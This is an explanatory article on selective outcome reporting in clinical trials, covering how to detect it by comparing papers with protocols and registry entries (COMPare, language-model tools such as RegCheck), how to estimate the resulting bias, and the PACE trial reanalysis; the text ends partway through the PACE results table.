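# Selectively reported outcomes in published evaluations: how to find them, correct them and stop them being cited

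## What selective outcome reporting is and why it misleads

Selective outcome reporting means publishing some of a study's results and leaving out others because of what they showed. Most of the evidence about it comes from clinical trials that randomly assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group.

In a hypothetical trial, a hospital tests an exercise programme on 200 patients with chronic back pain, half of whom follow it. The hospital's plan is to judge the programme by pain intensity after three months. Staff also record eleven other outcomes, including sleep quality, walking distance, mood, painkiller use and days off work. Pain intensity and nine of the other outcomes hardly differ between the groups, but sleep quality and walking distance are better in the exercise group, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04. The hospital publishes a paper on how exercise improves sleep and mobility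 in people with back pain, without mentioning the other ten outcomes.

### Terms and neighbouring problems

Each of the twelve measurements is an outcome, something an evaluation measures to judge the thing tested. Pain intensity is the primary outcome, the one the researchers named in advance as the basis for their main conclusion. The other eleven are secondary outcomes. An outcome is prespecified if the researchers recorded it in a dated document before anyone could know the results, usually the trial's protocol or its registry entry. The protocol is the full written plan of the trial, including its outcomes and how staff will measure them. The registry entry is a shorter version in a public database, such as the American ClinicalTrials.gov, which time-stamps it. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required trials to be registered before the first patient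 enrols if they are to be published in its member journals.

An outcome's name does not fully define it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current reporting standard for trials, which asks authors to state what they measured, in what form they analysed it (the final value, say, or the change since the start), how they summarised it across patients, and at what time point. If any of these is left open, investigators can choose it later. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of the same bleeding outcome. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups and equals 1 when there is no difference, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94 depending on the definition, and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. The reanalysis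 shows how much the result for a single named outcome can depend on its definition, but it did not establish that the original investigators had picked theirs for its result.

Selective outcome reporting happens within a published study, whereas publication bias keeps entire studies out of the literature because of their results. Smyth, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Frequency and reasons for outcome reporting bias in clinical trials*, call selective outcome reporting potentially the more serious threat, because the results look unselected and the reader has no sign that a larger set existed.

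Selective outcome reporting also differs from fraud. Nobody at the hospital made up a patient or altered a number, and anyone who reran the two published analyses would get the same p-values. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) place such practices in the grey area between good practice and misconduct, and stress that researchers often do not understand the consequences. There is usually more than one defensible way to analyse a dataset, and a researcher who has seen the results can find sincere reasons to prefer the analysis that gave a favourable one.

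Changing a trial's planned outcomes is legitimate if the report discloses the change. A questionnaire may turn out to be unusable, or a better measure may become available while the trial is running. Under the CONSORT standard, authors should list important changes made after the trial began, including any outcome that they did not prespecify, and give the reason. Readers can then judge the changes. Outcome switching means replacing, dropping or redefining prespecified outcomes, or adding new ones, without disclosing it.

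### The arithmetic of many outcomes

By the usual convention a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. This means that if the treatment did nothing, a difference at least as large as the observed one would turn up in fewer than 5% of trials. A trial with one outcome and a useless treatment therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. With k outcomes that are independent of one another, the chance that all of them escape a false positive is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one is

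1 − 0.95^k.

For the twelve outcomes of the back-pain trial, this comes to 46%, so even if the programme had no effect on any of them, the hospital would have at least one statistically significant result to report nearly half the time.

That figure counts differences in both directions, but a hospital with an exercise programme would be unlikely to promote it with a significant result showing that exercise worsens sleep. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), from the American drug regulator, the FDA, uses "endpoint" to mean outcome and counts only false results that favour the treatment. These make up half of the 5%, so each outcome has a 2.5% chance of producing one, and the formula becomes 1 − 0.975^k.

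| Independent outcomes tested | At least one false positive, either direction | At least one false positive favouring the treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 7% |
| 6 | 26% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 12 | 46% | 26% |

Even on the stricter count, twelve outcomes raise the error rate about tenfold. Separate time points, doses and patient subgroups also add tests, as described in the FDA guidance, so a trial with few outcomes can still have many chances of a false positive.

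Measuring twelve outcomes does no harm if all twelve are published, because a reviewer can then ask for a correction. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives about 0.004, and p-values of 0.03 and 0.04 are well above it. When the other results are left out, readers don't know that a correction is needed. Bishop and Thompson (2016), in *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining to detect rate of p-hacking*, call the missing measures "ghost variables". Without them, the published p-values make the findings look much less likely to be due to chance than they are. A larger trial does not help either, as sample size gave no protection in Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations with 30 to 300 people per group.

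The formula assumes that outcomes are independent, but outcomes measured on the same patients rarely are. People who sleep badly also tend to be in a low mood and to walk less. If the exercise group happens to get a few more good sleepers, it will probably also have better moods and longer walks, so twelve tests give fewer than twelve separate chances of a false positive. If all twelve measures rose and fell in perfect step, they would amount to one test, and the false-positive rate would return to 5%. In Bishop and Thompson's simulations, the rate was around 40% with unrelated outcomes and around 12% when the correlation between outcomes was 0.8, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means in perfect step.

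Bishop (2023), in *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies*, converts a set of correlated outcomes into an effective number of tests. When every pair among N outcomes has the same correlation r, that number is 1 + (N − 1)(1 − r²). Moderate correlation gives less protection against false positives than one might guess, since twelve outcomes correlated at 0.5 still count as about nine tests. At 0.8, they count as about five.

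Correlation between outcomes can also make false positives cluster in the same trials. With twelve outcomes and no real effect, the average number of false positives per trial is 12 × 0.05 = 0.6, whatever the correlation. If correlation makes fewer trials produce any false positive, the trials that do must average more of them. Better sleep and longer walks in the same paper can then look like two findings that support each other, when one lucky allocation of patients could have produced both.

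### How common it is

Researchers usually measure selective outcome reporting by comparing the primary outcome in a trial's registry entry with the one in its paper. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 27 studies that made this comparison, which covered a median of 65 trials each. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 17% to 45%. Jones and colleagues judged most of the studies to be at moderate to high risk of bias.

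A later and larger review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), pooled 70 articles covering 6,314 studies and estimated that 29% to 37% had a primary outcome discrepancy. Its agreement with Jones and colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems, because it included nearly all of the articles they had used. The later review also found secondary outcome discrepancies in 50% to 75% of studies. Only 4% to 19% of studies with a discrepancy disclosed one, so legitimate, declared changes of plan appear to be the exception. Almost all of this literature only counts discrepancies, but one of the 89 articles in the full review, the COMPare audit of five medical journals, also tried to get them corrected.

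Most of the trials behind these numbers are old. *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, by Cristea, Naudet and colleagues, examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024, across all specialties and journals. Researchers had registered 69 of them (53%) no later than 30 days after the trial began. In 24 of those 69 (35%), a primary outcome differed between registry and paper in what it measured, how or when. The sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 24% to 47%, and a single researcher extracted the data. Still, the rate is close to the one Jones and colleagues reported almost a decade earlier. Of the 69 trials, another six had papers that named no primary outcome, and two had registry entries too vague to use. A reader could therefore confirm for only 37 of the 130 trials (28%) that the published primary outcome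 was the one the researchers had registered in time.

### What a discrepancy does and does not reveal

Counting discrepancies doesn't show why they arose. Jones and colleagues found that a median of 50% of outcome changes favoured a statistically significant result, and the 2023 review reported a share of between 49% and 66%. Some changes made for innocent reasons would also favour significance. None of the nine studies that compared industry-funded trials with others found significantly more discrepancies in the industry trials. Eight found no significant difference and one found fewer.

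To learn why outcomes go unreported, Smyth and colleagues compared protocols with papers and then interviewed 59 trialists by telephone. Sixteen had analysed a prespecified outcome and not reported it, and in 15 of those cases the omission was related to the result. Another 17 had collected data that they never analysed, and in four of these cases the direction of the main findings had influenced the decision. Among the 21 trials that came from a random sample, 14 had at least one unreported outcome, but Smyth and colleagues classed only six as biased, meaning that the results had influenced the omission. The trialists generally seemed unaware of how their omissions affected the evidence. These numbers probably understate the problem somewhat, because most of the investigators approached never gave an interview and the industry-funded ones were less likely to take part.

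Discrepancies can be frequent without clearly favouring positive results. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* covers interrupted time series, studies that track a measure before and after an event such as a new health policy. Three quarters of the 44 studies had a discrepancy, yet they fully reported 91% of the favourable results and 87% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. By contrast, in the four studies of trials that *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* brings together, the odds of full reporting were 2.2 to 4.7 times higher for significant outcomes than for non-significant ones. This comparison is better evidence of bias than any discrepancy rate because it shows whether incomplete reporting was related to the results.

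The headline rates may also be too low, because registry entries can change. Most of the studies in the 2015 review compared papers with the entry as it stood on the day of the search, and they found a median discrepancy rate of 26%. The six that used the outcomes registered before enrolment found 41%. Jones and colleagues infer that researchers often edit the entry afterwards to match the paper. The 2023 review found a difference in the same direction, but it was not conclusive.

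Counts of selective reporting leave out trials without a usable plan. In the median study that checked, 15% of registry entries defined the primary outcome unclearly or not at all, and nearly half of the trials in the 2024 sample had no timely registration to compare with. Researchers' own accounts are a poor substitute for a timely registration. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* reports that, of 72 research teams that had registered late and answered the journal's question about it, 60 said they had registered in advance.

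Registry comparisons also concentrate on the primary outcome, while much of the selection may happen among the other outcomes. In *Metaresearch on patient-reported outcomes in trial protocols and results publications*, Taji Heravi, Gryaznov and colleagues used full protocols held by ethics committees to track outcomes that patients report themselves, such as pain or quality of life. Of 264 trials with available results, 44% reported all of these outcomes as planned and 21% reported none. A trial can also report every planned outcome but select among analyses, which a comparison of outcome names would miss. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* gives the example of a paper that counts only the patients who followed the treatment as instructed, when the plan was to count everyone assigned to it.

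### Beyond clinical trials

Selective reporting also happens outside medicine. Stefan and Schönbrodt observe that fishing for publishable results can occur wherever an arbitrary threshold decides what gets published. More broadly, selective reporting can occur wherever people see an evaluation's results before choosing which to show. For example, an AI developer might run a new model on thirty benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and announce the model with a table of ten. Scores vary with the choice of tasks, the wording of the instructions and luck, so the best ten of thirty will make the model look better than it is even if every number in the table is accurate. The 46% figure does not apply here, because the threshold is usually a competitor's score and not a p-value. But readers face the same problem, because without a list of everything the developer ran, nobody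 outside the company can tell whether the ten good results came from ten benchmarks or thirty.

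## Checking a published trial against its plan

The protocol or registry entry for a clinical trial often lists what the researchers planned to measure, and anyone who can get it can compare it with the published paper. This takes patience more than statistical skill. The best model to follow is COMPare, a project led from the University of Oxford. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015.

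### The procedure

1. Establish the date on which the trial began, and find the latest version of the plan dated before it.
2. List every outcome in that plan with its measure and time point, and mark the primary ones.
3. Search the paper and its appendices for each outcome on the list.
4. List every outcome in the paper that is not in the plan.
5. For each missing, altered or new outcome, check whether the authors declared the change.

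The cut-off is the start of the trial because the researchers may learn something about the results from the first patient onwards. If staff know who is getting which treatment, they can form an impression of the results within weeks. The CONSORT standard uses the same cut-off.

Each time point needs its own row in the list, because an effect can appear and later disappear. Time points are easy to confuse, as happened with a hepatitis C trial in COMPare's sample. One planned outcome was the absence of detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. The paper gave a figure for "week 4", but this was the fourth week of a twelve-week treatment, so the COMPare team marked the planned outcome as missing. The journal's editors had confused the two time points when they disputed this coding. Another planned outcome was the change in the amount of virus since the start of treatment. The paper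 gave the average at the start but no later average, so readers could not calculate the change, and the team marked that outcome as missing too.

Authors often rename outcomes between plan and paper, so searching the paper means looking for what was measured, not just the plan's wording. The COMPare team read the full report and appendices, checked every results table, and ran keyword searches before they marked anything as missing.

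Prieto and colleagues note that authors may also demote a primary outcome to secondary status or promote a secondary one. A demotion is worth recording separately from an omission because readers can still find a demoted outcome in the paper.

COMPare counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change, and it did not judge the authors' reasons. The team followed the same rule in its own paper, which identifies two outcomes that were not in the protocol as additions made at the end of the project.

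### Which document counts

Goldacre and colleagues looked first for a protocol dated before the trial began. If there was none, they accepted a later protocol with a change log from which they could reconstruct the original outcomes. If they had neither, they used the last version of the registry entry from before the trial started.

The protocol ranks first because it is the fuller document. In practice, the checker often has to rely on the registry, since only 29 of the 67 trials in the sample (43%) had a public protocol from before the trial started. Editors at one of the five journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected that registry entries are often vague or outdated and said they preferred to rely on protocols. Vagueness is a real problem, but this check needs an old entry. Also, none of the five *Annals* trials had a pre-trial protocol that an outsider could read.

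COMPare's ranking does not include the statistical analysis plan, a separate document that sets out how the researchers will analyse each outcome. They often finish it while the trial is running, so it can't replace the protocol as the list of outcomes. If its authors signed it before they could see results by treatment group, it can settle details that the protocol left open, such as how to handle patients who dropped out. If it adds or drops an outcome, the researchers should declare this like any other change made after the trial began.

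Sometimes two documents from the same period disagree. For one trial, the COMPare team found three different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol. Choosing whichever set fits the paper best would be a mistake. Goldacre and colleagues argue that such a trial has no properly prespecified outcomes, and that the authors should say so in the paper. A checker can compare the paper with each set and record each result.

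Vague entries are more common than conflicting ones. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) had people assess 538 outcomes registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before the trials began. Only 13% were completely defined, even when the time point was ignored. Only 22% made clear whether the outcome would be analysed as a number or as categories, such as average blood pressure or the share of patients below a certain level. An entry that lists only "pain" will match any pain scale in the paper, so the match is very little evidence that the trial reported what it planned. Goldacre and colleagues suggest labelling such cases "inadequately pre-specified".

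If there is no public plan, the next step is to ask the authors or the sponsor for the protocol. They may refuse, even if the paper promised access. The paper on one *Annals* trial stated that the protocol was available on request, but when the COMPare team asked for it, the drug company Gilead Sciences replied that it was confidential. A registry entry made after the trial started can still reveal later changes, though not earlier ones. The sample size calculation may also help, because researchers normally base the planned number of patients on the primary outcome. If the calculation uses pain and the abstract leads with sleep, the choice of main outcome has probably changed. These clues can't clear a trial, so one whose plan is unavailable should be recorded as "could not be checked" rather than as a pass.

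### What COMPare found

One researcher extracted the outcomes for each trial and a second checked them. A senior academic then repeated the extraction in full at a team meeting. This took one to seven hours per trial.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. The papers correctly reported 74 of 97 prespecified primary outcomes (76%) and 450 of 818 secondary outcomes (55%). Authors declared only 14% of the outcomes they added, leaving 365 undeclared, an average of 5.4 per trial.

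| Journal | Trials | Public pre-trial protocol | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Secondary outcomes reported correctly | Undeclared new outcomes per trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0% | 44% | 31% | 6.4 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0% | 25% | 72% | 8.3 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 54% | 82% | 70% | 4.1 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 13% | 71% | 65% | 8.0 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 86% | 96% | 47% | 2.9 |
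| All | 67 | 43% | 76% | 55% | 5.4 |

The figures for the *BMJ* and the *Annals* come from only a handful of trials, so they are weak evidence about those journals. Papers in the *New England Journal* were nearly perfect on primary outcomes but left out more than half of the secondary ones, so checking only primary outcomes would have missed most of the problem there.

COMPare's 87% is not comparable with the 31% that Jones and colleagues found in the median study, because COMPare counted discrepancies in any outcome and Jones and colleagues counted only those in primary outcomes. Thirteen of COMPare's trials (19%) left out a prespecified primary outcome altogether.

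The 23 primary and 368 secondary outcomes that were missing or misplaced, plus the 365 undeclared additions, make 756 discrepancies. Goldacre and colleagues know of two that they coded wrongly, an error rate of 0.26%. In both cases the outcome was in the running text of the paper, worded very differently than in the plan. The low rate is credible for false accusations, because the team published all its coding, and the trialists and editors it had criticised had good reason to look for mistakes. Nobody had a similar reason to point out discrepancies that the team had overlooked. The team did overlook some in at least one trial, where it found further misreporting itself after the journal's deadline for letters had passed.

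### One trial, line by line

According to COMPare's *Methods* page, every trial has a public assessment sheet that lists the prespecified outcomes, whether the paper reported them, and any outcomes the paper added. Dale (2016), in *Lessons in Outcome Switching*, goes through COMPare's coding of the ERASE trial, which *JAMA* published in 2015. ERASE tested a procedure to reopen narrowed leg arteries, combined with supervised exercise, in people whose legs hurt when they walk. The trial began on 17 May 2010 and its paper links to a protocol dated 2009, so there was no doubt about which document to use.

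| Outcome in the protocol | Number, counting time points | What the team found in the paper | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum walking distance (primary) | 3 | In a results table | 3 reported |
| EQ-5D, a general health questionnaire | 3 | Nothing | 3 missing |
| Rating Scale, a second health rating | 3 | Present, as "Rating Score" | 3 reported |
| SF-36 questionnaire: physical functioning | 3 | Present | 3 reported |
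| SF-36: physical role functioning | 3 | Present | 3 reported |
| SF-36: social functioning | 3 | Nothing | 3 missing |
| *Not in the protocol:* SF-36 bodily pain and general health | – | Present, with no explanation | 6 undeclared additions |
| VascuQol, a quality-of-life score for vascular disease | 3 | Present | 3 reported |
| Pain-free walking distance | 3 | Present | 3 reported |
| Ankle-to-arm blood pressure ratio, at rest and after exercise | 6 | Present | 6 reported |
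| Clinical success | 3 | Only "technical success" of the procedure | 3 missing |
| Costs | – | Authors state that they will publish these elsewhere | Declared, so not counted |
| Cardiovascular risk score | 2 | Nothing | 2 missing |
| Medication use | 2 | Nothing | 2 missing |
| Adverse events | 3 | Scattered mentions in the text | 3 missing |

The paper therefore reported all three primary outcomes and 21 of the 37 secondary ones. It left out 16 and added six.

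Some of these lines are matters of judgement. The protocol did not say exactly how the trialists would present adverse events. The team expected a percentage for each event at each time point, and judged the scattered mentions inconsistent with the plan. A more lenient coder would have counted the three adverse event outcomes as reported, which would raise the score from 57% to 65%. "Clinical success" is easier to judge, because the protocol defined it clearly and technical success of the procedure is a different outcome.

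The total of 16 is inflated because it counts six measures separately at every time point. But the proportion hardly changes if each measure counts once, because the paper omitted six of the protocol's 13 secondary measures.

The SF-36 questionnaire has eight subscales, and anyone who gives it to patients collects data for all eight. The protocol named three of them. The paper reported two of those and two others, and readers had no way of knowing that the selection had changed. The coding does not show whether the result for social functioning was unfavourable, but Dale points out that a doctor might want that result before recommending the procedure.

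### Changes hidden in the registry history

A trial can wrongly pass this check if the checker uses the latest version of its registry entry, which the researchers may have edited to match the paper. Visitors to the registry see this version first.

Researchers examined the archived registry entries of 1,746 randomised trials that ended at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017. In 23% of them, the primary outcome changed between the start of the trial and the latest entry. In 8% the change was major, meaning that a primary outcome was added, dropped, or moved to or from the secondary list. Major changes were made between the end of the trial and the publication of the paper in 49 trials, and after publication in 36.

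The researchers also read the papers for a random sample of 292 of these trials. In 172 of them, the primary outcome in the paper matched the latest registry entry. But in 41 of those 172, the entry had changed since the trial began, so checking the paper against only the latest entry would have missed a change in about one in four. Of the 161 trials with any change, in the registry or between registry and paper, only two had papers that mentioned it.

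Only 13 of the 41 hidden changes were major, and the minor ones include cases where the researchers just added detail to a vague entry. Counting only major changes, about 8% of the passes were undeserved. The coding also involved a fair amount of judgement. Two people comparing the same registry entry and paper agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

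ClinicalTrials.gov and the German registry both keep the old versions of each entry, so a checker can open the entry's history and pick the last version from before the trial's start date. For large numbers of trials, a free software package called cthist downloads all the versions automatically.

### Automated comparison

Few people compare trials with their plans by hand. In *RegCheck*, Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which 34% of medical journal reviewers had looked at a trial's registry information in the previous two years. They built a free tool, also called RegCheck, that uses a language model to help with the comparison.

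The user uploads the paper, supplies the plan as a file or a registry number, and chooses what to compare, such as primary outcomes or sample size. For each item, the software finds the passages in both documents closest to it in meaning. A language model then compares those passages and returns one of three verdicts, "deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence", along with the quotations it relied on. By default the model assesses each item separately, so a mistake about one does not affect the next. Because registry entries can be edited, it is safest to upload the pre-trial version of the plan as a file.

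Cummins and colleagues illustrate RegCheck's output with an invented diabetes trial. The registered primary outcome is the change in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, after 24 weeks, but the paper reports the proportion of patients whose HbA1c was below 7%. RegCheck marks this as a deviation, which a human reader could easily miss because the measure and the time point are the same. The plan also lists body weight as a secondary outcome, but RegCheck finds nothing about it in the paper. It marks this outcome "insufficient evidence" rather than "dropped" because the result might be in a supplement that nobody uploaded, so someone still has to check.

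RegCheck's accuracy has not yet been measured. Cummins and colleagues say it has often caught deviations that members of their team missed, but they call this anecdotal and advise users to verify everything while formal tests continue. Accuracy is hard to measure partly because experts disagree about what counts as a deviation. The main test will therefore be whether RegCheck's results agree with human checkers' results as closely as the checkers agree with each other.

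Ying and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on part of this job, comparing the pre-trial registry entries of 150 trials with the latest entries, which included the posted results. The models found 195 of the 203 outcomes that had disappeared (96%) and 422 of the 431 that were new (98%). They also found every switch between primary and secondary status. GPT-4o, one of the three, took about a minute and a half and cost $0.30 per trial.

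The models also did well at spotting changes in the definition of an outcome that appeared in both entries. They found 97% of the changed outcomes, and 95% of the outcomes they flagged had changed. The 95% is less impressive given that 84% of these outcomes had changed in some way, often just by becoming more detailed, so flagging every outcome would have been right 84% of the time.

*Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model* (Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues) used GPT-4o to check 27,227 trials of drugs regulated by the FDA. It found that 41% had changed their primary outcomes in the registry after the trial began, including 48% of industry-funded trials and 33% of the rest. The difference could mean that companies change their outcomes more often, or that they are more careful about updating their registry entries.

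The estimate is rougher than the sample size suggests. On 100 hand-labelled records, the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88 for added outcomes and 0.81 for removed ones. It was only 0.67 for modified outcomes, which were by far the most common kind of change in the results.

Both of these studies compared one registry entry with another, which is easier than comparing an entry with a paper because registry entries list outcomes in separate fields, whereas software has to find them in a paper. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) came closer to the real task by using pairs of primary and reported outcomes from published trials, though people had already extracted the outcomes. It tested small open models that run on a single graphics card. The best setup judged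 90% of 2,496 pairs correctly, but 79% of the pairs did not match, so answering "different" every time would have scored 79%. An older type of language model that other researchers had trained for this task did better, with F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.90 against 0.78, although on a somewhat easier version of the data.

All the models in these three studies date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable, so the results probably understate what software can do now. The kinds of error are still useful to know. The small models made mistakes with medical abbreviations and long sentences, and they tended to accept an outcome as a match when it had been reported only in part, such as pain alone when the plan was pain and knee movement. Ajdovec and colleagues reduced that last error by changing the instructions, but about a quarter of the matches from their best combination were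 still pairs of different outcomes. Anyone who uses such a tool should therefore check the matches as well as the deviations, because a switched outcome wrongly accepted as a match will otherwise be missed.

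## Recovering the unreported results and measuring the exaggeration

A discrepancy between plan and paper doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong, because the missing result may have been just as favourable as the published ones. To find out, someone has to obtain the missing result, or at least work out how much difference it could make.

### Where missing results turn up

The quickest place to look is the registry. ClinicalTrials.gov has a results section with a table for each registered outcome, and US law requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to fill it in, normally within a year of collecting the last primary outcome data. The tables sometimes include outcomes that the journal article left out.

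Regulators hold much more information on drug trials. To sell a drug in the United States, a company must give the FDA its trial results and protocols. FDA reviewers assess the planned primary outcome, and the agency posts their reviews of approved drugs online. Regulators also receive clinical study reports, in which companies describe each trial in full, often over thousands of pages. The European Medicines Agency publishes some of these and releases others on request. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) compared the study reports of 101 trials with all public information about the same trials. The study reports gave complete information on 86% of the outcomes that matter to patients, against 39% for journal articles and registry results combined. Such reports also made it possible to reanalyse Study 329, a trial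 of an antidepressant in adolescents.

Drug regulators rarely review trials of exercise, surgery or psychotherapy, so the next step is to write to the authors. A request for one number, such as the average sleep score in each group at three months, is easier to grant than a request for the whole dataset. If the authors refuse and work at a public institution, a freedom-of-information request may succeed. Such requests can obtain a state university's data or a regulator's files, but not a company's own archive.

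Anyone who obtains data on individual patients can reanalyse the trial according to its original plan. But a critic can select results as easily as the original authors did, so it is best to write down the analysis before opening the data. Reproducing a published result first is a useful check on the dataset. The reanalysis should also list every necessary departure from the plan.

### When nobody will release the data

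Reviewers who pool trials often know that a result is missing and can't get it. They then have to judge whether it is missing because of what it showed. Kirkham, Dwan and colleagues (2010) developed the ORBIT classification for this purpose in *The impact of outcome reporting bias in randomised controlled trials on a cohort of systematic reviews*. It has nine categories, labelled A to I, and four of them indicate a high risk of bias:

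- A: the paper states only that the result was not significant.
- D: the authors analysed the outcome, but the paper gives no result.
- E: the authors measured the outcome, and the reviewer thinks they probably analysed it too.
- G: the paper never mentions the outcome, but a trial of this kind would almost certainly have measured it, as a cancer trial would record deaths.

Kirkham and colleagues checked their classifications against what 62 trialists told them. The scheme correctly identified 88% of the cases with bias and 80% of those without.

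ROB-ME, a newer tool published by Page, Sterne and colleagues in 2023, assesses a pooled result instead of a single trial. Reviewers draw up a grid of trials and outcomes, then mark which results are missing and whether they are missing probably for reasons related to the result itself. They also consider whether entire trials may be missing. They then answer a set of questions to reach a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

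A sensitivity analysis can estimate the size of the bias, which neither tool does. Suppose ten equally large trials tested a treatment for pain. Six report an average benefit of 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the other four report only that the difference was not significant. Pooling the six gives 8 points, but if the treatment had no effect in the other four, the average over all ten is 6 × 8 / 10 = 4.8 points.

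A reviewer can also set limits on a result reported only as "not significant". If each trial's standard error is 3 points, a non-significant result must lie within about 5.9 points of zero. The average over all ten trials is therefore between 2.4 and 7.2 points, which is positive even in the worst case but always below 8. If patients only notice a benefit of 5 points or more, the conclusion depends on whether the four missing results average more than 0.5. When the papers don't mention the outcome at all, the reviewer has no such limits and can only try a range of assumptions.

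Kirkham and colleagues made similar adjustments to 42 statistically significant pooled results. Eight were no longer significant after adjustment, and 11 had overestimated the effect by at least 20%.

### The PACE trial: old and new definitions

Critics of the PACE trial eventually obtained its data, and they and the trial's researchers have argued in print about what the data show. PACE tested treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, an illness of long-lasting, disabling fatigue that exertion typically makes worse. Between 2005 and 2008, the researchers randomly assigned 641 British patients to four groups. All the patients could see a specialist doctor, and three of the groups also had up to 15 sessions of therapy, with a different therapy for each group. Cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT) challenged patients' beliefs about their symptoms and encouraged a gradual return to activity. Graded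 exercise therapy (GET) increased their physical activity step by step. Adaptive pacing therapy taught them to live within the limits of the illness.

White, Sharpe and colleagues (2007), in *Protocol for the PACE trial*, made fatigue and physical function the primary outcomes, both measured by questionnaires patients filled in. The trial would count how many patients in each group improved on fatigue, function and both. Recovery was a secondary outcome with stricter criteria. The protocol appeared two years after the first patient joined, but both sides treat it as the original plan.

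The published papers used different definitions of improvement and recovery. *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues, 2018) compares them. Patients counted as improved if they met both improvement criteria and as recovered if they met all four recovery criteria.

| Criterion | Protocol | Published papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improved: physical function (0 to 100, higher is better) | Score of at least 75, or a rise of 50% | Rise of at least 8 points |
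| Improved: fatigue | At most 3 of 11 items worse than before the illness, or a fall of 50% | Fall of at least 2 points on a 33-point scale |
| Recovered: physical function | At least 85 | At least 60 |
| Recovered: fatigue | At most 3 of 11 items worse | At most 18 of 33 points |
| Recovered: patient's rating of overall health | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
| Recovered: diagnosis | Meets none of three definitions of the illness | No longer meets the trial's entry definition, which includes severity thresholds |

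The primary analysis changed too. The main paper, published in *The Lancet* in 2011, compared the groups' average scores on the two questionnaires instead of counting patients who had improved. The averages were significantly better after CBT and GET than after pacing or medical care alone. The same paper reported improvement under the new definition as an additional result, and a 2013 paper used the new definition of recovery.

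### How the data came out

In March 2014 a member of the public, Alem Matthees, asked Queen Mary University of London for a selection of patients' scores. He wanted an anonymised spreadsheet with one row per participant (Stevens & Bolton, *Disclosure of clinical trial data ordered*). The university refused, and Matthees complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the British freedom-of-information law. The Commissioner rejected all four exemptions the university had claimed and gave it 35 days to hand over the data (ICO, 2015). The university appealed, and a tribunal heard the case over three days in April 2016 (Eliot Smith, 2016, *Tribunal orders release of PACE Trial data (courtesy of Valerie Eliot Smith)*).

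The main dispute was about privacy. The university argued that a determined intruder could identify the patients. CMS's *University ordered to disclose clinical trial data to a third party* explains why the tribunal disagreed. The spreadsheet would contain no direct identifiers such as sex or ethnicity, and recognising anyone from scores that vary from day to day would probably take a medical professional willing to break the law. The university also relied on an exemption for ongoing research, but this came into force only after the request, though it would be available against a similar request today.

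Queen Mary University of London had a reasonable case for controlled access. In its statement on the ruling, it pointed out that it had already shared data with researchers who signed a confidentiality agreement and had a prespecified analysis plan. Such a plan would also protect against selective reanalysis. But Applied Clinical Trials' *Tribunal orders release withheld data London trial* quotes the tribunal on the university's "seeming reluctance" to engage with academics who might challenge its findings. The tribunal ruled for disclosure by two votes to one in August 2016. The university, which had spent over £200,000 on legal fees for the appeal, released the data that September.

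Other requests about PACE failed. ICO's *Queen Mary University of London* (2013) upheld the university's refusal to release minutes of the trial's committees, though the university has since posted minutes of nine steering committee meetings. *Queen Mary University of London (Education (University))* (2015) allowed the university to reject a request to know when the recovery criteria had changed, on the grounds that it was vexatious. ICO's *Decision notice* (2016) also allowed it to reject as vexatious a request for the averages and other summary figures from the fitness test. By then, the trial's leaders had faced many requests, a public petition, and formal complaints to their funders and publishers.

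### What the reanalysis found

The day before the release, the trial team posted its own analysis using the protocol's definition of improvement. Its rates agree with those of Wilshire and colleagues, so the two sides disagree only about what the rates mean. Within two weeks of the release, Matthees and others published a first reanalysis of recovery on Virology Blog, *No 'Recovery' in PACE Trial, New Analysis Finds* (2016).

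| Result after one year | Medical care alone | CBT | GET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improved, published definition | 45% | 59% | 61% |
| Improved, protocol definition | 10% | 20% | 21% |
| Recovered, published definition | 7% | 22% | 22% |
| Recovered, protocol definition | 3% | 7% | 4% |

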